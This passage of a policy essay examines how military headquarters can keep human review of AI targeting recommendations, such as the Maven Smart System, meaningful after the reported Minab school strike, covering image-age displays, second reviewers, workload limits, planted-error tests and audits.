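An officer who can see that a label depends on an old image knows to check that label more carefully. The Minab case is discouraging, because commanders reportedly went ahead despite general warnings about old data.

A more specific display might work better than a general alert, but it has to show the date of the newest image or report that supports the label, separately from the date of the last approval. Senator Kaine's office wrote that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", so a "last reviewed" date would have made the entry look more current than it was.

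A stricter design would block the nomination of any fixed target whose supporting image was more than, say, 30 days old, unless a named officer waived the rule. This wouldn't depend on a busy person noticing a warning. If 600 of 1,000 targets had images that were too old, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to check each one against a new image, the work would take 200 hours, or about 17 shifts of 12 hours. The headquarters would also need satellites or drones to take the new images.

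Displays can show uncertainty as well as age. A score of "80 percent likely to be a depot" is useful if about 80 of every 100 buildings with that score turn out to be depots. Someone has to test this in the area of operations, because a score that is accurate in open desert may be too high in a town. Without that test, the number may only make officers more confident, as the words "extensively tested" did with the West Point cadets.

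### Judging first, and adding a second reviewer

An officer who records her own view before seeing the software's answer can compare the two. But every participant in the aircraft experiments made their own judgment first, so the results don't show how much this order helps.

Having officers make their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation also removes much of the time the software saves. If a headquarters handles 100 recommendations a day and each unaided judgement takes ten minutes, the extra work comes to almost 17 hours a day. Requiring unaided judgements for a random tenth of recommendations would take less than two hours, and the headquarters would still learn how often its officers disagree with the software and how often they then change their minds. It could also include some images that the software had not flagged, so that officers could find launchers the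 software missed.

A second reviewer helps most if that person knows something the first does not. Skitka's pairs watched the same screen and did no better than students working alone. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) describe a better arrangement, in which each team member may know only part of the situation but the team as a whole must know all of it. Their example is the Reaper drone, whose pilot and sensor operator work with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst.

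In the warehouse case, the first reviewer could read the target folder while the second, without opening it, looked up the address in recent images, local maps and civilian reports. The second reviewer would have a fair chance of finding the food market. The two would compare notes only after each had reached a view. At 15 minutes per target, the second review adds 25 hours of work for every 100 targets, so a headquarters might reserve it for buildings in towns.

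American forces used to do something similar. Human Rights Watch describes improvements made before the Iran war, including the use of several intelligence sources and of teams that advised on the civilian environment. Such a team is a second reviewer with separate knowledge. Central Command's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts, so restoring it would take far less staffing than requiring a second signature on every target.

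### Limiting the number of targets per reviewer

Limiting how many targets each officer reviews per shift preserves the time that every other measure requires. If a review takes 15 minutes and officers should be busy for no more than 70 percent of a 12-hour shift, each can review about 33 targets. A headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations a day would then need about 30 reviewers on duty each day, or would have to leave some recommendations unused.

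Operators seem to have had little time for review in the Iran war. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment calls the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result, but he gives no figures. The 70 percent mark comes from studies of people supervising machines, so the right limit for targeting may be quite different, and a headquarters would have to find it by testing.

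Targets above the limit would have to wait or go to another reviewer, because a limit would do little if they went through automatically. Commanders would also need a way to exceed the limit in an emergency, with a record of who did so and why. If commanders exceed it every day, the headquarters has too few reviewers or too many targets.

### Making choices in advance

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe what people need to control a system, either while it is operating or by setting limits beforehand. They illustrate their five patterns of control mainly with drones and robots. The last column here applies them to a headquarters.

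| Pattern of control | What people need | Example in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| One person, in real time | Situational awareness | An officer judges each nomination |
| A team, in real time | Situational awareness across the whole team | Reviewers use different sources and compare notes |
| Precise instructions beforehand | The ability to anticipate what may happen | "List long vehicles on this road until noon" |
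| A goal set beforehand | Anticipation, and an understanding of how the system pursues goals | "Find the enemy's ammunition supply" |
| People and machines as a team | Justified trust, built up over time | An agent that raises doubts and asks for guidance as it plans |

The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for a specified kind of radar and attacks it, follows precise instructions. It can search for only two hours, so the person who launches it has to predict events only that far ahead. Instructions to decision-support software could also have a time limit. A rule that vehicles on a certain road are probably military might be sensible at first but become dangerous a few days later, when refugees start to use the road.

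Prior control fails when something unforeseen happens. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of someone who plans a drone's route around a village's sacred buildings but doesn't anticipate a funeral procession. Setting a goal is harder still, because people also have to predict how the system will pursue it. They can do this without an engineer's knowledge, just as a driver can use a navigation system safely without knowing its algorithm, because its behaviour is familiar and the roads are predictable.

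When they wrote, the researchers thought AI was too limited for real teamwork with people. Language models have improved greatly since, but trust in an agent would still have to come from a record of its performance. The researchers recommend the less direct patterns of control only for a compelling reason, such as a fast tempo, poor communications or too many machines to supervise. High risk and an unpredictable setting favour direct control. This reasoning is based on theory rather than an experiment, but it clearly supports direct review by a team for most strikes on buildings in towns, which are risky and rarely need a decision within seconds.

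Another proposal, called "Synthesized Command & Control", would turn a commander's preferences and intent into software constraints, so that the software only generates options within them. According to Developments Today's summary of the reasoning, first published by Breaking Defense, approval at every step gives up the speed of AI, while approval only at the end leaves the commander with formal authority but little influence. This describes the problem well, but the solution is hard to carry out, because an instruction such as "avoid harm to civilians" has to become a rule about distances, sources and numbers, and officers who disagree about what the instruction means will also disagree about the rule.

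The headquarters must also keep track of who can change such settings. Janes (2026) understands from Palantir representatives that a force can automate parts of the platform behind Maven so far that, once an operator approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human remains in the loop and that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". The customer therefore chooses how many people look at a target after the first approval, and a later commander could quietly reduce that number.

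### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more publicly available (open-source) intelligence and has stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

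All three changes address known failures in the Minab case, but The Yeshiva World gives no figures on how many errors the new checks catch or how often they raise false alarms.

One program can check another only if it has different information. If both programs read the same database entry, the label, the coordinates and the target's history may agree because they all come from the same mistake. Using a second company's model for the check would not help. Open-source checks look more promising than searching existing records for contradictions, because a recent satellite image or a school's website is a separate source. However, an enemy could invent a school online to protect a depot, and a village clinic may have no website.

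Maven's growth could make independent checks either easier or harder. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems that the military used to analyse data (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Connecting systems might have brought the analyst's 2019 note about Minab to a commander's attention. But if the platform merges conflicting records into one entry, reviewers will not see the disagreement. Maven should keep both records visible and show where each came from.

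Flags can also save a lot of work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian buildings, and the software flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 military ones. At half an hour per target, checking the 116 flagged targets takes 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But two civilian buildings remain on the list unflagged, and officers may take the lack of a flag as reassurance, as some staff reportedly did with Minab.

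Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an officer may accept a flag and drop a target, and someone else may still find the same wrong entry a month later. Senator Kaine's office asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows. A simple rule would bar anyone from revalidating an entry while a doubt about it is open, and require a named person to resolve the doubt by a set date.

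Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Palantir's statement that it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the data is consistent with this. Requiring a check for such deficiencies in the contract would have been easier than adding one during a war.

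### Why a low override rate proves little

The easiest way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they reject the software's recommendations, because the system's logs already contain this override rate. But the rate can be low because the software is good or because the reviewers are passive, as in this invented example.

| | Good software, attentive reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers |
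|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 50 |
| Recommendations rejected, all of them wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 45 |

A high override rate is no better as evidence of effective review, because reviewers may be rejecting sound advice. If a headquarters made the rate a target, officers could meet it by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

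The rejection rate is still useful for comparing people who do the same work. If four officers receive random shares of the same list, and three reject about 2 percent while the fourth rejects almost none, a supervisor should find out why. A sudden fall in the rate after a software update is also worth checking, although the update may simply have improved the software.

### Planting errors and counting catches

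To measure how well officers detect wrong recommendations, an organisation has to know which ones are wrong, so exercise organisers can plant errors. They might change a label so that it contradicts a photograph in the folder, which tests whether officers read the folder. They might leave an old entry in the database when the evidence against it exists only outside Maven, which tests the whole process. To test for errors of omission, they could stop the software from flagging a launcher that is visible in an image.

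If a team catches all 29 planted errors, the result supports a detection rate above 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. A team that caught only 90 percent of such errors in the long run would have about a 4.7 percent chance (0.9^29) of catching all 29. If the team misses one error, it needs to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim. Smaller tests support much weaker claims. Catching 19 out of 20, for example, supports only a rate above about 78 percent at the same confidence level.

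This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all 29 plans recommend an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, an officer who thinks of checking the forecast will catch every one, so the test is closer to having one error than 29. The errors also have to be realistic. Organisers who invent errors may make them too obvious, so they should draw on real failures, such as the Minab entry with its old imagery.

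The organisers must count the sound recommendations the team rejects as well as the planted errors it catches, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. They must also record how long the review takes.

A realistic test takes many hours because real errors are usually rare. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, a test with 29 errors needs 1,450 recommendations. At 15 minutes each, that is about 360 hours of reviewing, or 30 shifts of 12 hours. Raising the share of errors to 10 percent would cut the work to about 73 hours, but officers who keep finding mistakes will look harder than they do on an ordinary shift, so their score would be too high. Spreading the test over several months of routine training would reduce this problem and wouldn't take many people away from their work at once.

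Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when the software is nearly always right. Reviewers can miss these errors in a training queue without harming anyone, but planting false targets in live operations would be dangerous because a missed one could lead to a strike.

These tests could fill a gap in NATO's work. Boardman and McNeish list sample requirements for military AI, including that the system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and act. They leave each project to decide how much time is sufficient and how to test it, probably with users in a live or simulated setting. A project could specify that trained officers who review four targets an hour must catch more than 90 percent of planted errors, with 95 percent confidence, and the armed force could then refuse software that fails the test.

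In live operations, auditors can recheck a random sample of approved targets against sources that the first reviewers did not use. If they find no errors among 300, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of approved targets have errors that those sources could reveal. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

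The auditors need protection from the people whose work they check. After the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency carried out the third stage of the damage assessment on its own initiative, as it usually did. The result contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and it angered the White House. Cohen reports that the agency's director later lost his job. Nobody ordered the same stage for Minab. A deputy who saw the director lose his job may hesitate to start another audit without permission.

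### Comparing a large staff with a small one

The same method can measure what a headquarters loses when it cuts staff. A fair test has to separate the effect of having fewer people from the effect of giving each person more work. The table shows how many recommendations, including the planted errors, each staff would receive in a shift.

| | 10 recommendations per officer | 30 recommendations per officer |
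|---|---|---|
| Twelve officers | 120 | 360 |
| Four officers | 40 | 120 |

If the four officers catch errors well with ten recommendations each but badly with 30, the problem is workload, and limiting the number per officer would help. If they do worse than the twelve even with ten each, the missing colleagues probably knew something useful, which a limit would not replace. If they do as well as the twelve at both levels, the case for a smaller staff is much stronger.

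A test would need about 60 planted errors for each of the four arrangements to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 70 percent. The actual number would be higher, because errors caught by the same team are not fully independent. Several teams should take part, each trying the arrangements in a different order, so that practice doesn't favour whichever comes last.

The pilot headquarters that Richards and Arrington propose would be a good place to start testing human review. If the pilot measured only speed and the quality of plans, it would have the same gap as the Air Force trials. It should also include difficult days, when the organisers cut the network link or send the section chief home.

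### Which decisions can wait

Every check takes time, and an enemy who skips such checks may fire first. If a launcher will fire in ten minutes, a half-hour review of the target will end too late to prevent the launch.

This is a good argument against applying the same review to everything, but software has often saved far more time than a check would take. In the earlier example of the targeting cell, software cut the time to build a target folder from four hours to 15 minutes. Adding a half-hour check would bring the total to 45 minutes, still more than five times as fast as before.

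A headquarters can concentrate its checks by sorting decisions according to how urgent they are and how easily it can reverse them.

| | Easy to reverse | Impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Sending a drone to look at a convoy: approve quickly and review later | Firing at an incoming missile: limits set in advance, rehearsed crews and a short check |
| Can wait | Drafting a supply plan: check a sample | Striking a fixed building: a new image, a separate source and a second reviewer |

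The school in Minab belonged in the bottom right corner. Shooting at an incoming missile is the hardest case, because a wrong decision can kill a friendly pilot and a late one can kill the crew. People have to exercise most of their judgement before the alarm, when they choose the software's settings and decide whether the system may fire automatically.

Commanders in a hurry will be tempted to call every target urgent. Urgency should therefore depend on whether the target might move or fire, not on the campaign's timetable. An officer could record the reason for urgency in a sentence, and auditors could later check how many fixed buildings were processed as urgent.

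Planted-error tests would show commanders how many more errors get through when reviews are faster. Suppose a team catches 90 percent of errors with 15 minutes per review and 60 percent with five. If a day's list contains 20 wrong recommendations, the team would miss two with the longer reviews and eight with the shorter ones. A commander may accept eight misses for missile launchers in open country, but that would be hard to justify for buildings next to homes.

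The war with Iran gives some reason to doubt that more strikes per day will bring victory. By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might have gone worse, and early strikes on launchers may well have saved lives. But a few more days spent checking fixed buildings seems unlikely to have changed the outcome.

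Sorting decisions in this way would also make it easier to pause after a disaster. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Hudson borrows the "error budget" from software engineering, where a company stops releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level. Hudson wants grave civilian harm to trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. Stopping all strikes mid-war could put soldiers at risk, and few commanders would agree to it. After Minab, however, Central Command could have kept attacking launchers while suspending strikes on fixed buildings listed in the same database until someone had looked at a recent picture of each one.
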